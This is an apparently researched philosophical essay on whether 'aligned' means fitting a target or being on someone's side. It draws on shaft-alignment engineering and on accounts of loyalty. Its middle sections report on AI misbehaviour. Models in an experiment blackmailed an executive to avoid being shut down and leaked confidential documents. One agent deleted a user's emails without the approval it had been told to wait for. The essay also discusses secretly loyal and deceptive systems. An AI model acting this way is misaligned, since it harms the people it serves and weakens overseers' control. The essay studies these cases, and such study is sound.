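# Does "aligned" describe how an AI system fits a target or whose side it is on?

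## Two readings of "this system is aligned"

In artificial intelligence, "alignment" usually means the problem of getting a system to act as people intend or as their values require. It also means the property a system has once its makers have solved that problem. Researchers, companies and regulators call systems "aligned" or "misaligned" without all meaning the same thing. Some mean that the system matches a standard, while others mean that it is trying to help or is on the right side. The disagreement is partly about words, but the meaning people have in mind affects the practical conclusions they draw, such as whether a system needs repairing or guarding.

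Two ordinary cases show the difference. A greenhouse thermostat has a faulty sensor that reads two degrees high. The gardener sets it to start the heater at 1°C, but the heater starts only when the air has fallen to −1°C, and the seedlings freeze. An employee of one firm secretly works for its rival. She keeps regular hours and does her job well, but she passes the customer list to the rival. The gardener and the firm were both let down by something they relied on, but they respond very differently. The gardener recalibrates the sensor and thinks no more about it. The firm, once it finds out, has reason to distrust even the employee's good work. Someone who calls an AI system "misaligned" could mean that it resembles the thermostat or that it resembles the employee.

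On the **fit reading**, an aligned system is like the thermostat. "Aligned" means that some feature of the system fits a target, whatever the system's attitudes, if it has any. The target is what the speaker measures the system against, such as an instruction, an intention, a written specification or a set of values, and the misfit is the distance between that feature and the target. On the **loyalty reading**, an aligned system is more like the employee, because "aligned" describes what the system is trying to do or whose side it is on.

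The two readings can lead to opposite verdicts on the same case. A devoted bookkeeper who adds badly is loyal to her firm, but her accounts don't match the receipts. An employee loyal to a rival firm may hand in reports that meet every requirement of her job description. Judged by their work, only the employee is aligned with the firm, but judged by whose side they are on, only the bookkeeper is.

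### How many places the words take

A predicate is what remains of a simple sentence when one takes out the names, and logicians classify predicates by how many names they need. "Is hollow" needs one name, so it is a one-place predicate. "Is taller than" needs two. Yudkowsky (2008), in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, described the common error of treating a two-place predicate as a one-place predicate. His example is the old pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. The artist, Fred, assumes that the monster will find her attractive because she simply is attractive, overlooking that attractiveness depends on the admirer as well as on the thing admired. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a building is on the left or the right side of the road without asking which way the traveller is going.

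Leaving out a place is sometimes legitimate, however. Programmers use a technique called currying to fix one argument of a two-place function and get a one-place function back. For example, plus(2, 3) returns 5, but if a programmer supplies only the 2, the result is a function that adds 2 to any number it is given, so it returns 9 when given 7.

The same device explains how "this system is aligned" can make sense without naming a target. Write Aligned(*t*, *x*) for "*x* is aligned with *t*". If the gardener fixes *t* as "starts the heater within three degrees of the setting", the result is a one-place predicate that the greenhouse thermostat satisfies. If she fixes *t* as "within one degree", the thermostat fails. Both verdicts are true, and two gardeners who disagree about whether the thermostat "is aligned" may have fixed different targets without saying so. Similarly, a chatbot that misleads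 a shop's customers by following the shop's instructions exactly is aligned with the instructions but misaligned with the customers' interests. A listener who hears only that it is "aligned" has to guess which target the speaker meant.

Alignment is a relation (as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, also hold), but that does not favour the fit reading, because loyalty is a relation too, since a person is loyal *to* someone. The employee is loyal to the rival and disloyal to the firm that pays her. When her manager calls her "disloyal" without qualification, he has fixed the firm as the other party, just as the gardener fixed a tolerance.

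According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty*, the legal scholar George Fletcher held that loyalty always relates three things: a loyal party, an object of loyalty and a competitor whom the loyal party would refuse to follow. The entry's counterexample is a friend who gets up at two in the morning to fetch someone whose car has broken down. The friend makes a sacrifice, but there is no competitor. A defender of Fletcher's view could reply that the friend shows love rather than loyalty, but it is hard to see why the friend couldn't show both. Whether or not Fletcher is right, both readings of "aligned" describe a relation, and we can't distinguish them by counting the things related.

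The two readings differ over what kind of thing can be called aligned. On the fit reading, it can be anything with a feature that can be compared with a target, such as an axle, a pay scheme or a language model. On the loyalty reading, it can only be an agent, in the philosopher's sense of something with aims or attitudes. "Loyal" is an agent-only predicate, meaning that it can be true or false only of an agent.

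The readings also differ over what makes something aligned. For the thermostat, it is a match between the displayed temperature and the real one, and once the gardener has checked that, there is nothing more to find out. For the employee, it is an attitude, and her work could match her job description perfectly whether or not she was loyal. The encyclopedia's entry gives a working definition of loyalty as a practical disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, where persisting may require sacrifice. The loyalty reading of "aligned" requires less. A system would satisfy it merely by trying to do what its user wants, which researchers call intent alignment, even if it did not value the user at all.

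These two differences usually go together, but they need not. Leonard Dung counts a model as aligned if its goals, values or objective function correspond to those its designers want it to have (one of several definitions quoted in Thorstad 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*). The part about goals suits the loyalty reading, because only something with goals can satisfy it. But a correspondence is what makes the model aligned, which suits the fit reading. Mixed definitions like this are one reason researchers can use the word for years without noticing that they disagree.

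Some philosophers hold that one can be loyal only to persons or groups, and that someone who sticks to a principle shows integrity or commitment instead. Others, following Josiah Royce, allow loyalty to causes. On the stricter view, a system could fit a written specification but could not be loyal to it.

### Disloyal axles and neutral stones

A mechanic can say "the axles are misaligned", but "the axles are disloyal" sounds odd because disloyalty seems to be the wrong sort of thing to attribute to axles at all. Philosophers call such sentences category mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives examples such as "The number two is blue" and "The theory of relativity is eating breakfast", which are odd in a way that the plain falsehood "2 + 2 = 5" is not.

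Theorists disagree about how to define a category mistake and why it sounds odd. Some attribute the oddity to grammar, others to a lack of meaning or truth value, and others to a failed presupposition. The last account is the easiest to apply to axles. A speaker who says "George stopped smoking" takes for granted that George once smoked. Similarly, a speaker who calls something green takes for granted that it has a colour, and one who calls something disloyal presumably takes for granted that it can take sides.

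Presuppositions survive negation, so we can test for one by negating the sentence. "The number two isn't green" is as odd as "the number two is green", and "the axles are not disloyal" is as odd as "the axles are disloyal". Stating the presupposition as a condition helps. "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" is strange, but not in the same way, and "if axles could take sides, these would be disloyal" seems to avoid the original oddness too.

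The contrast between the two sentences about axles shows only that "aligned" can apply to things that are not agents. The word may still have a different sense when people apply it to AI, since many words change sense with their subject (a sharp knife, a sharp student). A defender of the loyalty reading can say that "aligned" does so whenever its subject has aims.

We also can't tell whether AI systems are agents from how sentences about them sound, because whether a sentence sounds like a category mistake depends on what the people in the conversation assume. The encyclopedia's example is "The priest is pregnant", which sounds odd to speakers who assume all priests are men but ordinary to those who know that some churches ordain women. "The chatbot is disloyal" probably works the same way. A listener who thinks of the chatbot as a text predictor will hear a metaphor or a confusion, while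 one who thinks it has aims will hear an accusation.

The word "loyal" has no sharp boundary, since people also apply it to organisations and dogs. The encyclopedia's *Loyalty* reports Fletcher's remark that a dog distracted by a burglar's steak "does not betray its owner; its training has simply been inadequate." The dog wants the steak, so it has aims of a kind, yet Fletcher treats its failure like the thermostat's rather than the employee's. If he is right, having aims is not enough to make something capable of betrayal, and an AI system could pursue goals yet be no more disloyal than the dog.

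The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) sets out Aristotle's distinction between contradictories and contraries. "She is sitting" and "she is not sitting" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. Contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false. A dog, for example, cannot be both black all over and white all over, but it may be brown. "Loyal" and "disloyal" are contraries, and a stone is neither. Aristotle would have counted "the stone is not disloyal" as true, since he counted "Socrates is not sick" as true even if Socrates does not exist. The sentence about the stone sounds odd to modern readers, but on either view it does not follow that the stone is loyal. A person can also be neither, such as a temporary worker who does her contracted hours and has no feelings about the firm either way.

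This affects what an evaluator may conclude about an AI system. Suppose she establishes that a system has no aims of any kind. On the loyalty reading, it is then neither aligned nor misaligned, just as the stone is neither loyal nor disloyal. So she could not call a system aligned just because she had ruled out hostility. On the fit reading, once she has fixed the feature, the target and a tolerance, anything to which the comparison applies is aligned if it falls within the tolerance and misaligned if it doesn't. This verdict is easier to reach, but she learns less from it about what the system might do next.

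### Hazards and threats

The thermostat and the employee are dangerous in different ways. The USGS's *What is the difference between hazard and risk?* defines a hazard as a dangerous process, phenomenon, substance, activity or condition that may cause death, damage or disruption. The definition does not mention intent. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (2010) has a narrower entry for the accidental hazard, which arises from negligence, error or unintended failure. Its example is a chemical storage tank in a loading area with no concrete barrier around it.

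A threat, by contrast, has both the intent and the capability to do harm, while an adversary may have the intent without the capability, according to a DHS note on the word "adversary". DHS also recognises a category of "adaptive risk", which covers threats that people cause on purpose, including insider threats. These people can change their behaviour in response to protective measures. If the firm locks the filing cabinet, the employee can photograph the screen instead, whereas the thermostat's reading does not depend on whether the gardener is there.

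Official usage of "threat" is inconsistent. FEMA's *Definitions*, a short glossary from the US emergency-management agency, follows the same DHS lexicon in counting natural occurrences as threats, so a hurricane would qualify. The narrower sense is the useful one for the dispute about alignment because it distinguishes harm caused by a failure from harm caused by something working effectively towards an end. The distinction does not depend on the size of the harm, since an unprotected chemical tank can kill far more people than a disloyal clerk.

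When people warn about misaligned AI, they often mean that the system is closer to a threat than to a hazard, because it may do serious harm by competently pursuing the wrong end or by acting against the people who oversee it. This meaning, which "faulty" lacks, can be called *threat content*. Jha and colleagues similarly distinguish between harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence, and they find definitions of "misaligned" based on each. On one definition, a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short, in at least one respect, of the most competent outputs possible. On another, it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. A translation program that garbles every tenth sentence is misaligned in the first sense but, as far as anyone can tell, not in the second.

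Thorstad, who is sceptical of arguments that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity, shows that a definition of "misaligned" that doesn't mention a threat can be very easy to meet. If a misaligned system is one whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view, then a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. He concludes that an argument from misalignment to catastrophe needs a much stronger definition of "misaligned".

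The objection to the fit reading extends this point from goals to every feature and every target. If any misfit makes a system misaligned, then "misaligned" applies equally to the green-tea enthusiast and to a system working to escape human control, and the word no longer serves as a warning. But people who call an AI system misaligned usually intend a warning, so according to this objection, the fit reading must leave out the most important part of the word's meaning.

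## The case for the loyalty reading

The loyalty reading avoids this problem by making the warning part of the word's meaning. If an aligned system is one that is on its user's side, a misaligned system may be working for somebody else or for ends of its own. A defender can add that people usually want to know whose side a system is on before they give it the password to their bank account. They have more to fear from a system that works competently for a thief than from one that makes arithmetic mistakes.

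### Taking a side and staying on it

Philosophers differ over whether loyalty is mainly an attitude or mainly a way of acting. Keller (2007), in *What is loyalty?*, tried to define it without assuming that it is valuable, so a gangster's loyalty to his gang counts as much as a nurse's loyalty to her hospital. According to *The Limits of Loyalty*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book containing this chapter, Keller concluded that to be loyal is to take something's side from a certain sort of motive. The motive must be partly emotional, respond to the thing itself, and refer to a special relationship that the loyal person believes she has with it. A woman who supports her brother in a quarrel because he is her brother probably meets these conditions. If she supports him only because the evidence convinces her that he is right, she also takes his side, but not out of loyalty.

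The emotional condition would exclude any AI system that has no emotions. But Keller's reviewer rejects the condition and argues that conduct comes first. The reviewer takes loyalty to be persevering in what a relationship calls for despite the temptations of self-interest, and says emotion plays a part in some cases but not others. John Kleinig takes a similar view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving the example of a lawyer who acts zealously for a client without any sentiment towards him. If the lawyer is loyal, loyalty doesn't require warm feelings, and a defender of the loyalty reading need not claim that chatbots have them.

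Loyalty can give someone a reason to keep helping when circumstances change, even if they have so far acted no differently from someone without it. In Kleinig's example, a loyal graduate gives $100 million to a university that is already rich, and an outside philanthropist gives the same amount for other reasons. The university gains equally from both, and the cheques don't show which donor is loyal. Suppose a scandal ruins the university's reputation the following year. The philanthropist can readily take his money elsewhere, but the graduate has a reason to stay and help.

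The economist Albert Hirschman treated this kind of persistence as the whole point of loyalty. Kleinig reports his view that institutions tend to decline, and that if everyone left at the first disappointment, nobody would remain to fix them. Loyalty keeps members in place while they complain. Kleinig thinks this is too narrow, since the graduate's gift repairs nothing, but Hirschman's account does show why loyalty matters to anyone who has to rely on someone else. A record of good conduct covers only the situations that have come up. An employee with a spotless record may never have received an offer from a rival firm, and calling her loyal is partly a prediction about how she would respond to one.

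Loyalty can also require disobedience. Kleinig points to the loyal opposition, which resists particular decisions for the sake of the institution that made them. An employee who refuses to shred records before an audit may be defying her manager in the firm's interest. Her conduct doesn't fit the instruction, yet it would be strange to say she had changed sides.

Loyalty isn't always good. A loyal Nazi is still loyal, and Kleinig groups loyalty with sincerity and courage among the traits that help people carry out their commitments, whatever those are. So on the loyalty reading, a system that faithfully serves a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster.

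Animals pose a harder problem for the loyalty reading. Keller holds that dogs can be loyal but not disloyal, because disloyalty takes motives and mental sophistication that they lack. His reviewer replies that a creature incapable of disloyalty must also be incapable of loyalty in the full sense. If AI systems are like dogs, on Keller's view some of them could be loyal but none could be disloyal, and on the reviewer's view none could be fully loyal either. Either way, calling an AI system "misaligned" could not mean that it is disloyal, and the loyalty reading would lose the warning that made it attractive. A defender can answer that a system doesn't have to betray anyone to be on the wrong side. A burglar's guard dog is on the burglar's side, and the neighbours have good reason to avoid it even though it has never betrayed them.

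### Trying to do what someone wants

The best-known version of the loyalty reading in AI research requires less than Keller or Kleinig does. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that by "alignment" he meant intent alignment. In this sense, a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want it to do. His stereotypical bad case is a system working at cross purposes to humanity. For example, the system might want a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish.

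Under Christiano's definition, taken literally, a thermostat is misaligned because it isn't trying to do anything. He presumably meant the definition to apply only to systems that try to do things, and the loyalty reading has the same limit.

"Trying to do what the user wants" is also ambiguous. Suppose a traveller wants an aisle seat, but her assistant believes that she prefers the window and books a window seat. In what philosophers call the *de re* sense, the assistant is not trying to do what she wants, because she wants an aisle seat and it is not trying to get one. In the *de dicto* sense, it is trying to do what she wants, because it aims to get her whatever she wants and is wrong only about what that is. Intent alignment has to use the *de dicto* sense, or every mistake about the traveller's tastes would count as a fault in the assistant's motives. An assistant that aims to get her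 whatever she wants will change the booking once it learns that she prefers the aisle, whereas one that simply aims to book window seats will not.

Defining alignment by motive means that an aligned system can be bad at its job. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect, and teaching it more about airlines would make it more useful but no more aligned. The definition separates incompetence from disloyalty, even though either can put the traveller in the wrong seat, because extra ability reduces the harm from incompetence and increases the harm from disloyalty. If the devoted bookkeeper from the previous section learns to add, her firm's accounts improve, whereas the firm is worse off if the employee who works for the rival learns to pick locks.

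People who expect AI systems to become much more capable have a reason to treat motive as a separate problem. As a well-meaning system learns more, many of its errors should disappear. It also has a reason to report its mistakes and to ask when it is unsure, because it wants what its user wants. A system with other aims has a reason to do these things only when honesty suits it, and it can use whatever it learns to pursue those aims.

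However, if "aligned" refers only to good motives, it cannot also mean "safe". A well-meaning system could believe a false moral theory and persuade millions of people to accept it, and it would do more damage if it were more persuasive. It could also build a more powerful successor and mistakenly give it different aims. Under Christiano's definition, these are failures of competence, but they could be as urgent as any failure of motive.

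Intent alignment also falls short of loyalty. A temporary worker may try hard all week to do what a firm wants, then do the same for its rival on Monday because the rival pays better. She satisfies Christiano's definition while she works for the firm, but she lacks the persistence that Kleinig and Hirschman describe, which is what made loyalty worth knowing about. The loyalty reading is more convincing if "aligned" means that a system is trying to do what its principal wants and would keep trying even if it got a better offer.

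### The system that would if it could

An imaginary case supports this reading. Suppose a company runs an AI system that would kill everyone in the building if it could get away with it. The company's safeguards are so good that it never can, and the system knows this, so it does excellent work year after year. Many people find it absurd to call this system aligned, because they take "aligned" to mean having good intentions, and this system has terrible ones. On their view, the company has contained a misaligned system, not built an aligned one.

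Other researchers don't use "aligned" to mean having good intentions, for which they would say "benevolent" or "well-intentioned". They point out that people call two countries aligned without supposing that either cares about the other. Two governments may cooperate against a common enemy even if each would gladly see the other fall. Their alignment depends on circumstances and capabilities as well as on what they want, and it may end once the enemy is gone.

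The comparison with countries partly supports the loyalty reading, because aligned governments are on the same side for the time being. But governments can take the same side without wishing each other well, and the imaginary case depended on ill will. If we know only that the murderous system does what the company wants because resistance is hopeless, we might call it the company's unwilling ally. The word "aligned" doesn't settle whether an unwilling ally counts as aligned. The case does show that good work doesn't reveal whether a system bears ill will, which the company badly needs to know because the safeguards might fail.

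### Models in the position of the employee

Experiments can test whether real systems behave like the employee who works for a rival. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 language models from several developers free access to a fictional company's email, and described the resulting danger as an insider threat. In their best-known scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with another system. When the model faced both the threat of replacement and a conflict over goals, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models passed confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched the goal they had been working towards.

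Lynch and colleagues gave the models ordinary business goals and did not tell them to harm anyone. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong, then went ahead because it would serve their goal. A loyalty reader will find this telling because a model that blackmails an executive to stay in operation has competently used what it knows against the person in charge of it, rather than misread an instruction or made a calculation error. The scenarios were artificial, though, and left the models few other ways to achieve their goals. Lynch and colleagues also knew of no such case in real use when they published.

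Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) are wary of inferring motives from this kind of study. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could learn human language. The ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as success. Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes.

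The objection applies easily to the blackmail scenario. The emails supply a secret, a deadline and an obvious person to threaten, and language models learn from large amounts of fiction in which such details turn out to matter. A model might write a blackmail letter because that is how such a story would continue, without wanting to survive or wanting anything else. In that case, words like "insider" and "blackmail" imply a motive that the experiment didn't show.

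An executive who receives the letter is in trouble whether or not the model wanted to send it, so one could reply that the motive doesn't matter. That trouble is a good reason to take the results seriously, but it doesn't support the loyalty reading. If only the letter matters, we can describe the problem as a misfit between what the model does and what its overseers want, without mentioning its allegiances.

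A better reply is to hold models to the standard we already use for people. Nobody observes an employee's loyalty directly, and Kleinig thinks conduct is the test of it. We change her situation, or wait for it to change, and see whether one motive explains what she does in each case. Experimenters can do the same with a model by removing the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals and checking whether the blackmail stops. Lynch and colleagues made comparisons of this sort. If a model also pursued the same end by new means when the story no longer suggested any, it would be less plausible that the model was merely continuing a story. On this reply, Summerfield and colleagues are right to demand stronger evidence, but their objection doesn't show that no evidence could be strong enough.

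A single incident rarely shows whether an AI agent was careless or defiant. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a security researcher at Meta who told her AI agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. The agent deleted emails from her inbox anyway. Either a careless assistant or a defiant one could have done this.

### Loyalty by design

The loyalty reading has so far required systems to have aims or attitudes, but some researchers call AI systems loyal without claiming that they have either. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call a system loyal to the degree that its designers have minimised conflicts of interest, made them transparent, and had the system put its users' interests first. They criticise products such as a shopping search that lists first whatever earns its company the most. A shopper may wrongly assume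 that the top result is the best one for her.

Loyalty in this sense comes in degrees, and people can inspect a product for it without asking how the system feels about its user. Aguirre and colleagues want designers to remove clear conflicts of interest and tell users about any that remain. They also want users or auditors to be able to see what the system is optimising for and, preferably, to adjust how it trades off, say, price against privacy.

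Aguirre and colleagues think that an AI system could be more loyal than a human professional because it presumably has no interests of its own. A doctor's salary or pride may conflict with what is best for the patient, but a system without interests would face no such conflict. Kleinig's account suggests the opposite conclusion. If loyalty means persevering at a sacrifice to oneself, a system with nothing to sacrifice has no occasion to show it, however reliably it serves someone.

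Aguirre and colleagues also discuss an objection from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A user has accidentally scheduled two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and one with the secretary-general. His AI assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Russell argues that a system could serve its user within the law and still treat everyone else badly. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's own values, including his consideration for others, so it wouldn't delay the plane if he wouldn't do so himself. They admit that this does nothing to restrain a user who doesn't care about other people.

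Lawyers have a more exact notion of loyalty. In agency law, the relationship arises when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses this body of law to analyse AI agents and counts loyalty among the problems they raise. Consent is the difficulty, because a chatbot can produce the words "I agree", but it is doubtful that it takes on a duty by doing so.

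Genasci Smith and colleagues place the duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy the agents. Software has no legal personhood, so a duty assigned to it would be unenforceable, and it has no assets to pay damages. Suppose an AI travel agent books an expensive hotel owned by the deployer's partner and doesn't mention a cheaper one with better reviews. Under this approach, the deployer has been disloyal to the traveller. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent's choices, and they could not steer users towards their own products in ways that materially harmed the users' interests.

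A related term, "secret loyalty", comes from AI security. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests and the people who operate, audit or use it have not been told. The actor might be a government, a company or a single executive. This definition, like the one from Aguirre and colleagues, depends on whose interests people have made the system serve, and it doesn't mention what the system values.

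These uses are probably not literal. A butcher files down a part in his scales so that they read 50 grams heavy. He has intentionally made the scales advance his interests and has hidden this from the customers who rely on them. The scales meet the definition of a secret loyalty, except that they are scales rather than an AI system. Yet nobody would say that they are loyal to the butcher, except as a joke, so a hidden design in someone's favour cannot be enough to make a thing literally loyal.

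Suppose his shop assistant also cheats the customers for him, but she looks for new opportunities, stops when an inspector walks in, and tries another method when the first one fails. We would readily call her loyal to him without needing to know whether she is fond of him. Some AI systems may be more like the assistant than the scales, because they can choose among many actions according to what would serve a given party. If "loyal" is literally true of such a system, that is because the system flexibly pursues someone's interests. The designers' intention explains only how it came to do so.

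A defender of the loyalty reading might instead broaden "loyal" to mean, literally, "designed to put someone's interests first". Many existing products would then be loyal or disloyal, and nobody would have to settle whether they have attitudes. But the scales would be loyal too, so the word would no longer apply only to agents. Loyalty would become a kind of fit in which the target is a person's interests, though still a demanding kind. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that a lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing, so good results for the client are not enough. But someone who favours the fit reading can add "never uses the client's information for other purposes" to the target.

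If defenders of the loyalty reading keep the ordinary meaning instead, they can still distinguish loyalty from fit and warn about systems that skillfully pursue the wrong party's interests. But "this system is aligned" then becomes a claim about what the system is trying to do and whether it would persist. A shopping assistant's design documents could show that its makers meant it to serve the shopper, but not that they succeeded.

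## The engineering sense of the word and its adoption in AI

Mechanics were aligning machines long before anyone thought of aligning an AI system, and they use the word precisely. For example, an electric motor may drive a water pump through a flexible coupling that joins their shafts. The machines are aligned when the two shafts lie along a single straight line, and the coupling then does little except pass on the turning force. If the shafts are misaligned, the coupling has to flex with every revolution, and the bearings carry a load that does no useful work.

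### Two shafts and a coupling

Industrial Press' *Machinery's Handbook, 31st Edition* (2020) distinguishes two ways that shafts can be out of line. Offset misalignment is the distance between the shafts' centres of rotation at the coupling, and angular misalignment is the difference between their slopes. Two parallel pencils lying side by side have only an offset, while two whose tips meet in a shallow V have only an angle. A fitter measures both in the vertical and horizontal planes, which gives four numbers to correct.

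The fitter will never get all four to exactly zero. The Acoustical Society of America's *Shaft Alignment Methodology, Part 2* (2017), which sets out the vocabulary of the American national standard, notes that perfect alignment is not achievable in machinery and defines a tolerance as the maximum allowable deviation from the desired values. A good tolerance is tight enough to prevent early wear and heavy vibration, but loose enough for a fitter to reach in reasonable time and at reasonable cost.

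The right tolerance depends on how fast the shafts turn. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide* (2008) reproduces limits from General Motors for a short coupling. They allow an offset of 0.005 inches at 600 revolutions per minute, 0.002 inches at 1,800 and only 0.0005 inches at 7,200. The limit on angle also falls tenfold over this range, from 0.010 to 0.001 inches per ten inches of coupling diameter. Two shafts with an offset of 0.003 inches are therefore within the limit at 600 revolutions per minute but outside it at 1,800.

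Small errors matter because bearings are sensitive to load. According to NASA's guide, the life of a ball bearing is inversely proportional to its speed and to the cube of the load on it. If misalignment increases the load by a quarter, the bearing lasts about half as long. The guide also cites a survey of the petrochemical industry in which precise alignment increased average bearing life eightfold, but it gives no details of how the survey was done.

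Shafts can be misaligned without having attitudes, and their misalignment can hurt people. The Acoustical Society of America's *Shaft Alignment Methodology, Part 1* (2017) lists hazards to personnel among the possible consequences of ignoring the standard, along with worn parts and unscheduled outages. The vocabulary defines the alignment of machinery by its effects, as the relative orientation of components that results in the least vibration or wear. Engineers aim for a straight line because they want machines that last, so the purpose behind the target belongs to the engineers.

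Engineers can measure the misalignment of two shafts as offset and slope, or as the angles at the flex planes, the two places where a flexible coupling bends. Vogel (2018), in *ANSI/ASA S2.75-2017/Part 1 Shaft Alignment Methodology, Part 1*, explains that the ANSI/ASA standard limits the angle at each flex plane because these angles reflect the coupling's work better than offset and slope do. In one of his examples, the offset at a flex plane is 0.004 inches and the planes are two inches apart, a ratio of 2 thousandths of an inch per inch. At 1,800 revolutions per minute, these shafts meet the standard's "minimal" grade, whose limit is 2.7 thousandths, but not its "acceptable" grade, whose limit is 1.31.

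For fitters used to the older method, the standard also gives limits for offset and slope. Vogel says anyone who meets these will also meet the flex-plane limits, but may have aligned the shafts more closely than necessary. So two shafts can pass the newer limits even if they fail the older ones.

Fitters normally align a machine while it is switched off and cold. Once it is running, heat and torque shift the casings, which can move the shafts out of line. Fitters therefore work out how far the machine will move and set the cold shafts out of line by that amount, so that they move into line as the machine warms up. Someone who checked the cold machine with a dial gauge would find this deliberate misalignment. *Machinery's Handbook* defines shaft alignment as making the shafts co-linear "when the machines are operating".

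### What an alignment claim has to specify

"The motor and the pump are aligned" is short for the claim that a feature *x* of a system fits a target *y*, over a range of conditions, by a stated measure, within a tolerance. Here, *x* is the position of the motor's shaft and *y* is the line of the pump's shaft. The range of conditions is normal running at 1,800 revolutions per minute, the measure is the larger of the two flex-plane angles, and the tolerance is 1.31 thousandths of an inch per inch.

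This can be written more compactly. Let *C* be the range of conditions, *m* the measure of misfit and *ε* the tolerance. For any condition *c*, let *x*(*c*) be the feature as it is under *c*, and *y*(*c*) what the target requires there. Then *x* is aligned with *y* if and only if

*m*(*x*(*c*), *y*(*c*)) ≤ *ε* for every *c* in *C*.

The two-place form Aligned(*t*, *x*) in the first section put most of this into *t*. The gardener's target, "starts the heater within three degrees of the setting", included a tolerance, but she didn't say whether the thermostat also had to work in a power cut.

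A speaker can easily make an alignment claim true by leaving difficult conditions out of *C* or raising the tolerance *ε*. A system that fits its target over all of *C* also fits it over any part of *C*, and one that fits within a given tolerance also fits within any larger one. Someone who chooses the conditions and the tolerance after seeing the results can call almost any system aligned, which is a good reason to ask for both in advance.

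"For every *c* in *C*" is a demanding condition. A fitter can more or less meet it, because steel expands predictably. The users of a language model may type anything, so its developers can test only a sample, from which they usually learn how often the model goes wrong. They then need to say how large an error they will accept in one case and how many errors they will accept overall. An average can hide the difference, because it could be the same for a medical chatbot that recommends slightly too much of a drug to each of a hundred patients and for one that gives 99 of them the right dose and the last one a lethal overdose.

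A video site's recommender is a simple example of the full form. Let *x* be the ten videos it places at the top of a viewer's page, and *y* the videos she will be glad the next day to have watched. The range of conditions is evening visits by adults in an ordinary week. The measure is how many of the ten she tells the site she regrets, and the tolerance is one. If the site surveys its viewers and they almost never report regretting more than one, it has good evidence that the recommender is aligned in this respect. The verdict might differ for children, at weekends, or if the target were the number of clicks the company hoped for. None of these verdicts depends on whether the recommender is trying to please anyone.

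The form can also cover attitudes. If a system has aims, *x* can be what it is aiming at, and *y* can be what its principal (the person or body on whose behalf it acts) wants. Alignment in this sense is very close to intent alignment. On the fit reading, a system's aims are among the features one can compare with a target, whereas on the loyalty reading they are the only feature that counts. The fit reading doesn't make aims any easier to observe. Nobody can find out what a language model's aims are as reliably as fitters can check a machine with dial gauges and lasers.

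### Three ways of filling in the form

Researchers who study "AI alignment" differ widely on what is being aligned and what it is being aligned with. Jha and colleagues find three main answers in the technical literature.

Jha and colleagues call one of these Task Reliability. Here *x* is measurable behaviour on a particular task, and *y* is what the developers intend. They place OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, under this heading. The paper says that language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text and are, in other words, "not aligned with their users". Under Social Judiciousness, *x* is the system in use, together with the people and institutions around it, and *y* is an external moral or social standard. A recommender that maximises clicks, as its designers asked, does well on Task Reliability but may still count as misaligned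 with society if it spreads addiction or polarisation. Under Takeover Avoidance, *x* is whatever a future, highly capable system optimises for, and *y* is any target that doesn't involve taking control from people.

Arguments about alignment often seem to be about *y*, particularly whose values a system should follow, but Jha and colleagues show that people may also disagree about *x*. An engineer may say that a recommender is aligned because it ranks videos as specified, while a critic says that it is misaligned because of what it does to elections. Both can be right because they are looking at different things.

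Improving one kind of alignment can damage another. A model trained to hallucinate less (to state fewer falsehoods as fact) is more reliable and spreads less misinformation. But someone worried about AI takeover may object that its better grasp of the facts would also make it better at deceiving its overseers. Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal can unify the three kinds of alignment, and compare them to "red all over" and "green all over", which cannot both be true of the same thing. They also hold that the term "AI alignment" has several meanings.

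The ideals conflict, but that doesn't by itself show that "aligned" has several meanings. A driver going from Brussels to Paris gets nearer to Paris and further from Berlin, yet "near" means the same thing for both cities. "Aligned" could likewise have one meaning while researchers fill in *x* and *y* in incompatible ways, as someone who favours the fit reading would say. A defender of the loyalty reading could reply that Takeover Avoidance is a special case, because it is the only ideal where *x* is something like an aim, and the only one where calling a system "misaligned" warns that it may turn on people. The form alone doesn't imply that warning, though it is compatible with it.

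Jha and colleagues don't specify the range of conditions, the measure or the tolerance in their two questions, but another of their distinctions concerns the range. They contrast checking that a system does what people want with checking that it avoids what they don't want. The two checks differ in practice, although "everything it does is wanted" is logically equivalent to "it does nothing unwanted". Evaluators doing the first kind of check look at a fixed set of tasks, such as a mathematics test, while there is no complete list of the ways a system could go wrong. So a model can improve on the tasks and get worse elsewhere. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, which hallucinated more than the company's earlier GPT-4.5.

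### Neither aligned nor misaligned

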